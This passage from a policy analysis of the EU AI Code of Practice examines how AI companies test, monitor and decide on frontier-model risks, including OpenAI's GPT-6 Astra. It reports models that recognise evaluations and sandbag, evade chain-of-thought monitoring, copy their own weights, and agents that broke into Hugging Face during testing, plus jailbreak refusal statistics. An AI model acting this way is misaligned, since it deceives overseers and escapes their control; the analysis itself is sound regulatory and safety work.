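Here N is the number of attempted attacks, p₀ is the chance that an attack succeeds without the model, p₁ is the chance with it, and D is the average damage from a successful attack. With invented figures of 50 attempts a year, a rise in the success rate from 2% to 12%, and €200 million of damage per successful attack, the extra harm is €1 billion a year. With the same model capability, it falls to €100 million if there are only five attempts, or if there are 50 but safeguards stop nine in ten attackers from getting any useful help.

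A real analysis would be more complicated. For example, easier attacks might attract more attackers, and defenders could use the same model to repair their systems. The Code doesn't require a numerical estimate, so a company may use a label such as "moderate", or a pair such as "probability: unlikely" and "impact: high". This flexibility is sensible where data are scarce, but a label is useful to a regulator only if the company explains why it chose that label and what would change it.

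Some frameworks come closer to this than a pure test of capability does. Google defines its cyber threshold as enough help with high-impact attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. Expected harm combines probability and severity, so Google must have some risk model behind the threshold. But the framework doesn't include the risk model's scenarios or figures, so a reader can't check whether a given test score corresponds to that much harm. The scenarios and figures would have to be in the Model Report.

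The choice of baseline also matters because it sets p₀. For biological and chemical threats, OpenAI compares a novice using the model with a novice who has unlimited access to tools available in 2021. The measured benefit would probably be much smaller if the comparison were with someone who already had a competitor's 2026 model. A fixed baseline keeps a company from treating each new model as harmless just because the previous one was nearly as dangerous.

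Even the score depends on choices that are easy to miss. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, gives an example from the system card for GPT-6 Astra. The model sometimes refuses dangerous requests during capability tests, and OpenAI counts those refusals as successes. If a model solved 40 of 100 tasks, refused 25 and failed 35, it would score 65% under this rule and 40% if refusals counted as failures. OpenAI's rule is cautious, because someone might later find a way around the refusals, but the score would overstate how much the released product helps an ordinary user.

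A company needs both figures for its risk estimate, because the Code requires the Model Report to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Martino Lena argues that choices like OpenAI's are value judgements, and that companies can present them as technical details because the Code leaves too many definitions to them. She is right that the Code doesn't require companies to identify such choices as value judgements. However, it does require them to explain how they scored each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office should at least be able to find OpenAI's choice.

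A few thresholds depend on events in the world, which no test of a model can measure directly. One of Google's applies to AI that has already accelerated AI development substantially beyond historical rates. Anthropic has one for a doubling in the pace of AI progress, and clarified in April 2026 that this doesn't mean a doubling of its researchers' productivity. Such thresholds are closer to the harm that companies worry about, but a company might recognise that a model has crossed one only after using it for months. Google says that it may use information about its own progress, as well as evaluations, to decide whether a model has crossed its threshold. A regulator would then need internal research records in addition to test scores.

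Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, an external study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, points out that a model with lower general capability scores may still be dangerous because of a particular tendency or the way people use it. A company that tests only for high capability could overlook such a model.

### Weaknesses in the test results

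Under Appendix 3, evaluations must have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Samwald and colleagues define internal validity as accuracy within the test. A company might show this with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the test questions were not in the training data. External validity means the results are a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Reproducibility means others can get consistent results with the same data and methods. Company frameworks rarely contain enough detail to show any of these, so the evidence has to come from the test records.

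#### Tests that have become too easy

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. This is a particular problem for safety frameworks because companies often use simple tests to rule out danger. OpenAI writes that low scores on some of its evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a new threshold, but that high scores don't prove it has. Once every new model scores high, the company has to rely on slower and more subjective evidence, such as expert opinion and red teaming.

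Anthropic and OpenAI both reported this difficulty in 2026. In February, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but wrote that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In August, OpenAI said that it "cannot rule out" the Critical level for Astra. OpenAI's policy for such cases is cautious, and the company has sometimes treated a model as over a threshold without direct evidence.

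Anthropic responded by committing to publish a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 report was the first under this commitment. Such a report is probably better evidence under the Code than another inconclusive test, because the company has to explain how harm could occur and why it thinks harm is unlikely. It also gives the AI Office an argument to challenge, although officials will find arguments harder to compare across companies than scores.

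Saturation could also make one of the Code's exemptions less reliable. A signatory doesn't need outside evaluators for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one it has already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible increases. If both models score 98% on a saturated benchmark, they will appear equal even if the new one is far more capable. The Code partly guards against this by requiring state-of-the-art benchmarks, a wide safety margin for uncertainty and no known differences that could materially increase the risk, but the company is the first to judge whether it has met these requirements.

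Some risks have far more good tests than others. Vanschoren describes cybersecurity testing as quite mature and manipulation testing as being at an early stage. He cites a survey of 144 safety evaluations, but notes that many such tests cover only narrow topics and that many use questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. His study dates from 2025 and relied on the third draft of the Code, so some of these gaps may have narrowed. It is still true, as he argues, that fixed benchmarks can miss unforeseen harms and that skilled adversaries may get around them.

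#### Abilities that the testers fail to find

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can, for example by giving it better tools, more computing time or extra training for a task. If testers do this badly, the model looks safer than it is. For example, a model that succeeds in only 2% of independent attempts has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). A tester who tried once would probably see it fail, while an attacker who could check each result might keep trying until it succeeded.

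The Code therefore sets two minimum standards. Testers must be at least as skilled at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and they must give the model at least the tools and software that the company expects it to have in normal use. In the example of criminals attacking a hospital, testers would have to give the model the hacking tools that such a group could obtain. A company can promise to do this in its framework, but only the test records can show which tools the testers used.

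Companies acknowledge that their tests may understate what a model can do. OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower limit on what a model might do in the real world. Google notes that others may put much more effort into drawing out a model's abilities than Google puts into assessing them. Anthropic began tracking such gaps systematically after finding some in its 2024 review.

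The time spent on testing is a simple check on its quality. According to the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and evaluation methods, to allow for designing, debugging, running and analysing the tests. OpenAI's two announcements about Astra were 17 business days apart. Testing began before the first announcement, so this gap doesn't show that the company fell short, but a dated log of the testing would show whether it did.

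Companies must also allow for models improving between tests. Google sets "alert thresholds" below its critical ones to warn that a model might cross the critical threshold before the next full assessment. Anthropic's first policy included a similar buffer for models that it scaled up sixfold. Anthropic later admitted that it did not have techniques to predict with confidence how capabilities would grow over that range, and that it had used rough predictions and observation instead. The reliability of an alert threshold therefore depends on how accurately the company can forecast its models' improvement.

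#### Models that recognise a test

A model might also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. The Code's definition of deception includes detecting an evaluation and underperforming on it, which researchers call sandbagging. Appendix 3 requires testers to minimise this risk with state-of-the-art techniques, such as additional training that draws out hidden abilities.

OpenAI's tiers for loss of control show why this risk is hard to measure. At the lowest tier, a model can recognise an evaluation when prompted, and may subtly underperform when instructed. At the middle tier, it can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods, including monitoring of its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. A model with this ability might therefore appear to lack it when tested. Reassuring results would become weaker evidence as models become more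 capable, although a poor result would still be a good reason for concern.

This is already a problem. Martino Lena reports that, according to the Astra system card, monitoring the model's reasoning had become harder and less reliable. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment (roughly, that it pursues the goals its developers intend) as the main safeguard. That decision may be defensible, but it requires strong evidence of alignment, and some of that evidence comes from the same kinds of test that a deceptive model could manipulate. OpenAI's cautious scoring rule wouldn't help much, because it applies when a model openly refuses a task. A model that deceptively gave a wrong answer instead would still get a low score.

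Google words its threshold for stealth and situational awareness to account for part of this uncertainty. A model reaches the threshold when Google "cannot rule out" that, without further safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. Google therefore doesn't have to prove that a model is deceptive before taking action.

Reassuring results are even weaker evidence when the sample is small. If a model shows no sabotage in 100 independent tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000 with the same confidence, a company would need roughly 30,000 tests with no sabotage. Both calculations assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use.

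### Monitoring after release

Because tests before release leave much uncertain, the Code requires companies to keep gathering evidence for as long as a model is on the market. Under Measure 3.5, they must look for information on whether a risk might have become unacceptable and whether the Model Report needs an update. Suggested methods include user feedback, bug bounties, studies with outside researchers, and privacy-preserving analysis of usage logs. A company that builds its own products on a model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, must monitor the model within those products. It must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, unless the model qualifies as similarly safe or safer.

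The AI Office discussed this measure with signatories on 17 July 2026. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that they discussed how information on real-world use could support monitoring and risk assessment. Such information could complement evaluations before release and help companies find and manage risks afterwards. The discussion wasn't formal guidance, but the word "complement" suggests that a company shouldn't expect a promise to monitor a model after release to make up for weak testing.

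Usage data are most helpful for common kinds of misuse. If a company detects 400 attempts a month to write malicious software with its model, it can replace a guess about N in its risk model with a count, though only a partial one because skilled attackers hide what they are doing. If people can download the model's weights and run it on their own computers, the company won't see that use. For such models, the Code suggests looking for signs of misuse in public forums, software repositories and known malware.

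Incident data are much less helpful for rare catastrophes. A year without a biological attack is likely whether the annual probability is one in 100 or one in 10,000, so it does little to show which figure is right. Near misses and failed attempts are more informative because they are more common. A company that records only completed harm will learn very little about its worst risks until a catastrophe happens.

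Frameworks describe monitoring in fairly general terms. OpenAI lists automated detection, human review, investigations and threat intelligence, and Google says it reviews information from monitoring "as appropriate". Neither description shows how much of a model's use the company examines or how often it misses something. Good monitoring can also be expensive. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computation, so a regulator might reasonably check that a company hasn't cut back its monitoring to save money.

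Monitoring of this kind also starts only when a company puts a model on the market, so it would not have covered OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. Other parts of the Code fill that gap. When companies list risks under Measure 2.1, they have to take account of incidents, including those involving similar models from other companies, so an incident like this should affect what a company looks for in its next model. A Model Report for a new agent that didn't mention the Hugging Face breach would raise doubts about the company's search for risks, even if its framework had a long section on loss of control.

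## Deciding when a risk is acceptable

A company could analyse a risk thoroughly and still release a model that is too dangerous, because estimating a risk doesn't determine whether it is acceptable. Commitment 4 of the Code of Practice covers the decision about whether to accept a risk. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory sets its criteria for acceptable risk and justifies them in its Safety and Security Framework. Under Measure 4.2, it may go ahead with a model only if it finds that the risks meet those criteria.

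The Code lets each company set its own limit on acceptable risk. A framework is therefore stronger evidence on this point than on testing, because a dated version can show what the company was prepared to accept before it saw a model's results.

### Tiers and safety margins

For each systemic risk, the company must define tiers based on what a model can do, and it may add other measures such as estimates of the risk itself. Samwald and colleagues require the tiers to be measurable and to include at least one that the model has not reached. If tiers don't suit a risk other than the four specified ones, the company can use other criteria. For loss of privacy, for example, it might set a maximum for how often the model reveals personal data in tests.

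Both rules could be a problem for OpenAI. Its public Frontier Governance Framework has no tiers for harmful manipulation, which is a specified risk. If Astra has reached the highest cyber tier in that document, OpenAI also needs to define a higher one. Otherwise, it will have no stated level of improved hacking ability that would make it reconsider. The full text that the AI Office holds may already deal with both points.

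The company must then explain how it uses the tiers to judge each risk and the overall risk, and why this keeps those risks acceptable. The overall judgement matters because small risks add up. If a model had a 1% chance a year of causing each of four independent catastrophes, the chance of at least one would be about 3.9% a year. A company that would accept a 1% risk but not a 3.9% risk could not justify approving the model by judging the four risks separately.

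A company must also leave a safety margin. Suppose it will accept at most a 1% chance a year of a serious attack, but thinks the true risk could be twice its estimate. It should then go ahead only if its estimate is 0.5% or lower. The Code requires the margin to reflect uncertainty about the model, the assessment and the safeguards. For example, the model may become more capable after the assessment, and someone might get around the safeguards.

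The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. Company practice gives little guidance either, because frameworks vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, found that they differ in how they define tiers and thresholds, how often they require tests, and how large a margin they leave between a test result and a threshold. Two companies could both report that a model was below the threshold even if one had left a wide margin and the other almost none. The Model Report has to give details of the margin, so the AI Office should be able to tell the difference.

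### What the thresholds leave open

A capability threshold determines when a company has to add safeguards, but not how much risk may remain once they are in place. To set that limit, a company needs a risk tolerance, which is the most risk it will accept, expressed as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might accept no more than a one in 10,000 chance per year that its model contributes to an attack that kills over 1,000 people.

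Stelling and colleagues found that every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, where 25% means a partial answer with few details. Companies could earn credit without giving numbers if they stated qualitative conditions that someone could check, but the researchers often found words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no such conditions attached.

Current thresholds are more specific than that about what a model can do, but they still depend on a good deal of judgement.

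| Threshold | What triggers it | What the company has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, chemical and biological weapons | Significant help to people with a basic technical background | How much help is significant |
| Anthropic, automated research | AI progress doubles in pace, with automation plausibly a substantial cause | How to measure the pace, and what caused the change |
| OpenAI, "Critical" cyber level | Finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance | How many systems, and how well protected |
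| Google, cyberattacks | Enough help to cause additional expected harm at severe scale | The probability and size of the harm |
| Google, stealth | Google cannot rule out that the model could significantly undermine human control | How much evidence would rule it out |

Google's cyber threshold comes closest to a risk tolerance because it refers to expected harm. But it is the level of risk at which Google acts, which may be well above or below the risk Google would accept afterwards. OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable is circular unless OpenAI explains what risk it would find unacceptable.

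The SaferAI researchers give two reasons for stating a risk tolerance explicitly. Without a stated tolerance, a company sets one implicitly through its choice of safeguards, and outsiders can't easily examine that choice. Stating a tolerance also lets outsiders see when the company weakens its standards. A company that raised its tolerance from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000 would have to defend the change, whereas one that had promised only "acceptable" risk could make the same change without revising its wording.

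Companies have some reason to be reluctant to set a numerical limit on risk. Nobody can estimate the chance of an AI-assisted biological attack very precisely, so an exact limit might give false confidence, and few companies would want to publish the number of deaths they are prepared to risk. But a company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk anyway. It could set a qualitative limit instead, such as a rule that testers with no specialist training must not be able to complete an attack on a simulated hospital network, even after a month of trying to get past the safeguards.

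The Code doesn't require a numerical tolerance either, so a low score from SaferAI isn't a breach of Measure 4.1. The company also has to explain why staying within its tiers keeps the risk acceptable, which is the harder part of the measure. According to a November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, many frameworks do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact. The AI Office can learn from a framework without that link when the company will act, but has little reason to think that the company will act early enough.

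There is also a case for taking the decision away from companies, since most of the people a catastrophe would harm have no say in how much risk a company accepts. In the UK, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) puts "Define the harms and acceptable risks" first in a list of ten gaps. In the EU, the company drafts its own criteria, which the AI Office can then challenge.

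### Forecasting the next tier

Signatories must also forecast in their frameworks when their models will reach a higher tier. The AI Office discussed these forecasts with signatories in March 2026, at the same taskforce meeting that covered harmful manipulation.

The forecasts matter because safeguards take time to build. Suppose a company expects to reach its next cyber tier in six months but needs nine months to set up the access controls that tier requires. Measure 4.2 requires the company to act even before the risk becomes unacceptable, if it can reasonably foresee that this will happen soon. It would have to speed up work on the controls, delay the model or plan a narrower release. Its own forecast would make it difficult to argue later that it had not foreseen the problem.

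This gives companies a reason to forecast late dates, or ranges so wide that they can hardly be wrong but are of little use, such as "between 2027 and 2035". But companies must justify their estimates, and the Code lets them draw on forecasts and surveys produced with other developers. If five companies expected a capability in 2027 and a sixth expected it in 2032, the AI Office could ask the sixth to explain. Signatories must also use their best efforts to collect information for these estimates after a model's release.

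Forecasts become more useful as evidence once their dates have passed. The safety margin has to account for how accurate similar assessments were in the past, and these arguably include forecasts. A company that reached a tier two years earlier than it had predicted should therefore set a wider margin next time. Such errors are quite likely, since OpenAI's first model at the "Critical" cyber level came only about seven months after its first at "High". A company that reviewed its framework only once a year could pass through an entire tier between reviews.

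Officials can also compare the forecast with what the company tells others, in statements such as Anthropic's November filing on automated research. If a company told investors that it had met a threshold while its framework put the equivalent tier several years away, the AI Office would have good grounds to question one of the two claims.

### When the risk is too high

Measure 4.2 applies to developing and using a model as well as releasing it. A company that finds the risks of a partly trained model unacceptable must make them acceptable and reassess the model before it continues training, even if it promises not to sell the model. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to restrict, withdraw or recall it.

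A company can withdraw a model only while it controls it. Once people have downloaded the weights, the company can't get them back. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) points out that even a model as large as Meta's Llama-3.1-405B fits on a USB stick. A developer of open-weight models can't undo a release, so it should probably leave a wider safety margin than a company that can turn off access.

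The company's Model Report must show how it reached the decision and whether governments, outside evaluators or anyone else influenced it. The most useful evidence for a regulator would be dates showing that the company set its criteria first, then got the test results and then made the decision. If the company changed its criteria after seeing the results, its records should show the change, because the Code requires a dated log of changes to the framework.

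A company with very lenient criteria could apply them honestly, approve a dangerous model and still comply with the wording of Measure 4.2. The AI Office would then have to object under Measure 4.1 that the criteria were inappropriate or that the company had not justified them.

### Marginal-risk clauses

Some companies' frameworks let them relax their safeguards because of what a competitor has done. These marginal-risk clauses are based on the reasonable idea of judging a model by how much it adds to existing risk, but choosing the baseline is difficult.

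GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* says it is often appropriate to compare a model with a world without AI, or with the models available in 2023, but raises more concern about comparisons with competitors' current models. A company making such comparisons might lower its safeguards if a competitor released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicated in their frameworks that they compared their models with competitors', though GovAI wrote its brief before Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026.

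When OpenAI announced version 2 of its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it said it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases "a high-risk system without comparable safeguards", according to the news report *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed" and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and would keep its safeguards at "a level more protective".

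These are real conditions, and outsiders can check some of them. A public acknowledgement would alert regulators, and people could test whether OpenAI's safeguards were stronger than its rival's. But the word "may" lets OpenAI decide whether to use the clause, and OpenAI also judges whether an increase in overall risk is meaningful.

#### How the baseline moves

Suppose that criminals attempt ten major cyberattacks a year and 1% succeed, so the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 a year. Suppose also that every company has promised not to release a model that adds more than 0.06 to that number.

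| Situation | Success rate | Expected successes a year | Added by the newest model | Within the limit of 0.06? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model available | 1% | 0.10 | | |
| A rival releases a model anyway | 3% | 0.30 | 0.20 | No |
| A second company releases its model | 3.5% | 0.35 | 0.05 | Yes |

The second company's model is more dangerous than its rival's, yet it passes the test that the rival's model failed. It would add 0.25 expected successful attacks a year compared with a world with no model, about four times the limit. If ten more models each added 0.05, all would pass, and the expected number of successful attacks would reach 0.85 a year, more than eight times the original figure.

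The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025 calls this a "boiling frog" scenario. To avoid it, companies or regulators must first set a stable threshold of tolerable risk and compare marginal risks with that threshold. In the example, a cap of 0.2 on the total would have blocked both models. The report's point was about releasing open-weight models, but the same arithmetic applies to models that stay on a company's servers.

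The limit in the example also does not include the safety margin. If the second company thought the true increase could be twice its estimate, its estimate would have to be 0.03 or lower, and its model would fail even with the rival's model as the baseline.

Small differences between models are also hard to measure. Researchers would need roughly 20,000 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the attack success rate from 3% to 3.5% at the usual 95% confidence level. Companies are unlikely to run 40,000 realistic attacks, so a claim that a model adds almost nothing to the risk a competitor's model already poses would usually rest on expert judgement.

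#### The case for a moving baseline

The best argument for the clauses is that one company's restraint may achieve very little. If the second company in the example held back its model, the expected number of successful attacks would fall only from 0.35 to 0.30, because criminals could still use the rival's model. The careful company would lose customers and perhaps influence, and legitimate users such as security researchers might move to the product with weaker safeguards.

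This argument is most convincing when the dangerous model is open-weight, because nobody can withdraw it. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) proposes basing the safeguards for an open-weight release on how capable it is relative to the best closed models. A release more capable than any closed model would need the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring, while one well below that level would need only light measures. A model that only equals the best closed ones would still need standard evaluations and shared safety guidance, so under this proposal a competitor's release would not excuse a company from testing.

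The Code contains one rule of this kind. Under Commitment 6, a company doesn't have to protect a model against theft if anyone can download a more capable one. This makes sense because a thief would gain little by stealing the weaker model.

This exemption probably counts against companies' own clauses, although companies might cite it as support. It covers only security, and it applies only if the better model is already publicly available for download. Samwald and colleagues wrote no similar exemption into Commitment 5, on safety mitigations, or into Measure 4.2, though they could have done so if they had wanted a competitor's conduct to excuse a company from those duties.

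#### The case against

One objection to this method is that two companies can each use the other's model to excuse their own. Suppose that two models each raise the success rate of attacks to 3% and that criminals need only one of them. Each company can correctly claim that withdrawing its own model would make no difference while the other remained available. The method would therefore attribute no added attacks to either model, even though together they have added 0.2 expected attacks a year.

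The risk also lasts longer once a second company has released an equivalent model. If the first company later repaired its model, or a regulator forced it off the market, the second company's model would still pose the same danger.

Stelling and colleagues warn that if companies measure risk relative to competitors, their standards could weaken together over time. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its competitor would slow this decline, but it doesn't set a minimum. Suppose OpenAI blocked 95% of dangerous requests and a rival with a comparable model blocked 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still be the more protective of the two, and a third company could then cite both to justify weakening its own safeguards. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, depending on how strictly OpenAI interpreted it.

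In general, these objections together seem stronger than the case for the clauses. The argument about restraint shows that a company may gain little by keeping one particular safeguard after the damage is done, but this doesn't justify companies announcing in advance that they may follow a careless competitor, because the announcement itself reduces what the competitor loses by being careless.

#### The AI Office's position

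The AI Office discussed these clauses with signatories on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the Office stressed that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. It also set strict requirements for evidence and procedure, so a company could not justify using the clauses simply by pointing to a competitor.

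In that summary, CADE describes the clauses as covering cases where a company considers advancing its models' capabilities in response to unsafe competitors. In its other account of the meeting, CADE describes them as covering changes to a company's safety approach. The difference matters little in practice under Measure 4.2, which applies both to developing a more capable model and to releasing one with weaker safeguards.

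The AI Office's position is stricter than the companies' clauses but more lenient than the literal text of Measure 4.2, which has no exception for competition. The position is consistent with Measure 4.2 if a marginal-risk clause is part of the company's criteria under Measure 4.1. The company would then be arguing that its model's risk is acceptable in the circumstances, not that it may release a model with unacceptable risk. Whether that argument succeeds depends largely on how the Code's phrase "systemic risks stemming from the model" is interpreted. A company could argue that the phrase covers only the risk its model adds to the risk from existing models. The AI Office could answer that a model which helps criminals carry out an attack is a source of that risk, even if they could have used another model.

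To rely on such a clause, a company should at least have to identify the competing model and show that it is comparably capable, that its safeguards are weaker and that the same attackers can get it. The company should also have to explain what it would do if the other model were withdrawn. A framework could set out this procedure in advance, but proving that the clause applied would also require test results for both models and evidence of how people use them.

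California's SB 53 constrains marginal-risk clauses less, because a company that lowered its safeguards under such a clause in its published framework would be following that framework. The Attorney General could check whether the company had met the clause's conditions, but would have little to enforce if the clause had none.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's original commitment to pause if its protections fell behind its models was close to what signatories later committed to under Measure 4.2. By the time of GovAI's brief on competitors, the commitment was no longer absolute, because it also depended on what other companies were doing. Anthropic removed it in February 2026 with Version 3.0 of the policy, which separated the company's own commitments from its recommendations for the whole industry.

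Anthropic's main reason was that the world could become less safe if Anthropic paused while developers with weaker protections carried on. The same argument supports marginal-risk clauses, but Anthropic applies it to its whole policy. Under a clause like OpenAI's, a company keeps its normal requirements until a particular competitor does something dangerous. Anthropic's new commitments take into account from the start that competitors might not match its safeguards.

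GovAI welcomed the honesty of this change but worried about its effect on other companies, and the Future of Life Institute wanted parts of it reversed. The critics have another good argument that a commitment to pause can be useful even if nobody ever pauses. If missing a deadline for safeguards would stop a valuable product, managers have a strong reason to meet it. The commitment also gives competitors and governments some assurance that Anthropic will hold back if they do. Anthropic's Risk Reports may give outsiders a better account of the remaining danger than the old policy did, but they don't create the same pressure.

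On its own, the new policy would not meet Measure 4.2, because the Code requires a company to stop when the risk is unacceptable, whatever its competitors do. It would also fail Measure 4.1, since it has no thresholds for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. But Anthropic can meet the Code's requirement to stop without making that commitment in its voluntary policy, as long as the version of its Frontier Compliance Framework that it gives the AI Office includes a commitment not to proceed while a risk is unacceptable.

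Anthropic's voluntary policy leaves it free to release a model whose safeguards fall short of its own recommendations for the industry if a competitor has already released something similar. If Anthropic did so, the AI Office could cite those recommendations as evidence of what Anthropic thinks adequate safety requires. Anthropic might reply that the recommendations describe what all developers should do together, and that one company can fall short of them without its model posing an unacceptable risk. That reply would succeed only if Anthropic had a separate standard for judging its own models, which the Code requires it to have written down before the release.

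## Putting safeguards in place and responding to incidents

Once a company has decided how much risk it will accept, it needs safeguards to keep its model within that limit. Commitment 5 of the Code of Practice covers safety, meaning what the model does and whom it helps, and Commitment 6 covers security, mainly against theft of the model. If serious harm happens anyway, Commitment 9 requires the company to report it.

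### What the Code requires

Under Measure 5.1, a company's safety mitigations must suit the way it releases the model and withstand attempts to defeat them, such as jailbreaking the model or retraining it to stop refusing. Samwald and colleagues list examples without making any compulsory. A company might filter its training data, screen the model's inputs and outputs, train the model to refuse some requests, or limit access to vetted users at first. A company that publishes the weights loses most of these options, because anyone who downloads the model can run it without the filters.

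The measure also requires safety mitigations to be "appropriate". The Code's glossary defines this as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. A company that promises "appropriate" measures in its own framework may mean something much looser.

The company must also test its safeguards, and the more its decision to accept the risk depends on them, the more thorough the tests must be (Appendix 3.3). If a company thinks a model would be too dangerous to release without a particular filter, a few quick attempts to get past that filter would not be enough. When testing a safeguard, the company must consider whether it works as planned, whether anyone has got around it, and how likely it is to become less effective. In the Model Report, the company must describe every safety mitigation and its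 limitations.

The company must specify which attackers its security is meant to stop. These must include insiders, as well as criminal groups of about ten experienced professionals who have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company, and who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. The company must add any other attackers it expects, which for a leading developer presumably means foreign intelligence services. The Code's definition of insider threats also includes AI models, since a model might copy its own weights to somewhere outside the company's control.

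Appendix 4 is far more specific about security than Commitment 5 is about safety. It calls for a register of every device that stores the weights, encryption with at least 256-bit security, background checks on staff, sandboxes around models, and a review at least every six months of which people and software can access the weights. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement in the Model Report. The AI Office could therefore check much of a company's security against a list, but it has to judge how well safety mitigations work.

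### Safeguards promised in advance

Some frameworks specify safeguards before the company has built the model that needs them. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards against chemical and biological weapons are an example. An inspector could later check whether each listed safeguard was in place.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is similarly specific about security, listing encryption, multi-factor authentication, approval by several people, detailed logs and outside audits. The public text is looser than Appendix 4 in places. In it, OpenAI promises "regular review" of who can access the weights, without the six-month limit, and doesn't specify which attackers the measures should stop. The full version that the AI Office holds may fill these gaps.

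OpenAI's safety commitments leave more to be decided later. In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI commits to ensuring that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, recommends the level and type of safeguards needed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't specify the level of assurance they must provide, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". That is a little harsh, because a promise to hold back a model until its risk is low enough is still a commitment. But OpenAI decides when the risk is low enough, so an outsider would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

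A company has good reason not to fix every detail early, because nobody in 2025 could have designed the best filter for a model built in 2027. The Code allows for this by requiring only a high-level description of the safeguards needed at each tier. A framework in which the company merely promised to develop suitable safeguards would probably fail even that requirement.

The measures for loss of control are the least developed. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework defines three tiers for this risk but ties no specific safeguards to any of them. The general section on safety mitigations mostly covers detecting problems after deployment through classifiers, human review and investigations. The clearest measure for containing the model itself is sandboxing, which is mentioned in one sentence under insider threats in the security section.

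Monitoring a model's chain of thought might help, but OpenAI describes models at its middle tier as able to evade such monitoring. The company would therefore need another safeguard ready before a model reached that tier, and the public text doesn't name one. The Code also offers limited guidance. It lists defences against models that subvert other safeguards among "emerging" mitigations, which suggests that its drafters had no established method to recommend.

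### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may not deploy a model at the High level until it has adequately reduced the risks. For a model at the Critical level, it must also reduce them adequately during development, even if it does not plan to release the model.

OpenAI applied some of these stricter controls to Astra before it was sure of the model's level. On 7 August 2026, when it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, it began monitoring all uses of the model with tools, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). When it confirmed the level on 1 September, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards had to cover both malicious people who use Astra for attacks and harmful actions that Astra takes without authorisation.

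OpenAI reported several steps, which differ a good deal in how easily anyone outside the company could confirm them.

| What OpenAI reported | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|
| It paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held its largest planned run until 28 August | Very little without the company's computing records |
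| It limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers | Ordinary users can see what Astra refuses them, but not how OpenAI vets the testers |
| Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of cyber jailbreaks, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model | Researchers can try their own jailbreaks, but need OpenAI's test set to reproduce the figures |
| In tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to break into surrounding systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56% of them | Testers would need the same environment and a version of Astra without its cyber safeguards |
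| A monitor stops actions that Astra may not be authorised to take | Users notice when it stops legitimate work, but not what it misses |

The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI followed its framework than they might seem. OpenAI attributed them to both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra, so they don't show that the threshold alone would have made the company stop. The framework's rule for Critical models also calls for safeguards, and pausing was one way to get time to build them.

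The refusal rate is a large improvement, but it is hard to interpret alone. If 8.5% of jailbreak attempts get past Astra's refusals and attempts are independent, someone who tries ten times has about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). OpenAI also uses classifiers outside the model. If, hypothetically, those stopped 95% of whatever got past the refusals, the chance would fall to about 4%. However, a clever jailbreak might well defeat both layers at once. The AI Office would therefore need a result for all the safeguards together.

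A regulator should also interpret the tests modelled on the incident with some care. OpenAI had trained Astra to respect security restrictions, so the regulator should ask how closely that training resembled the tests. If the two were very similar, Astra's good results would be a poor guide to how it would behave in unfamiliar situations.

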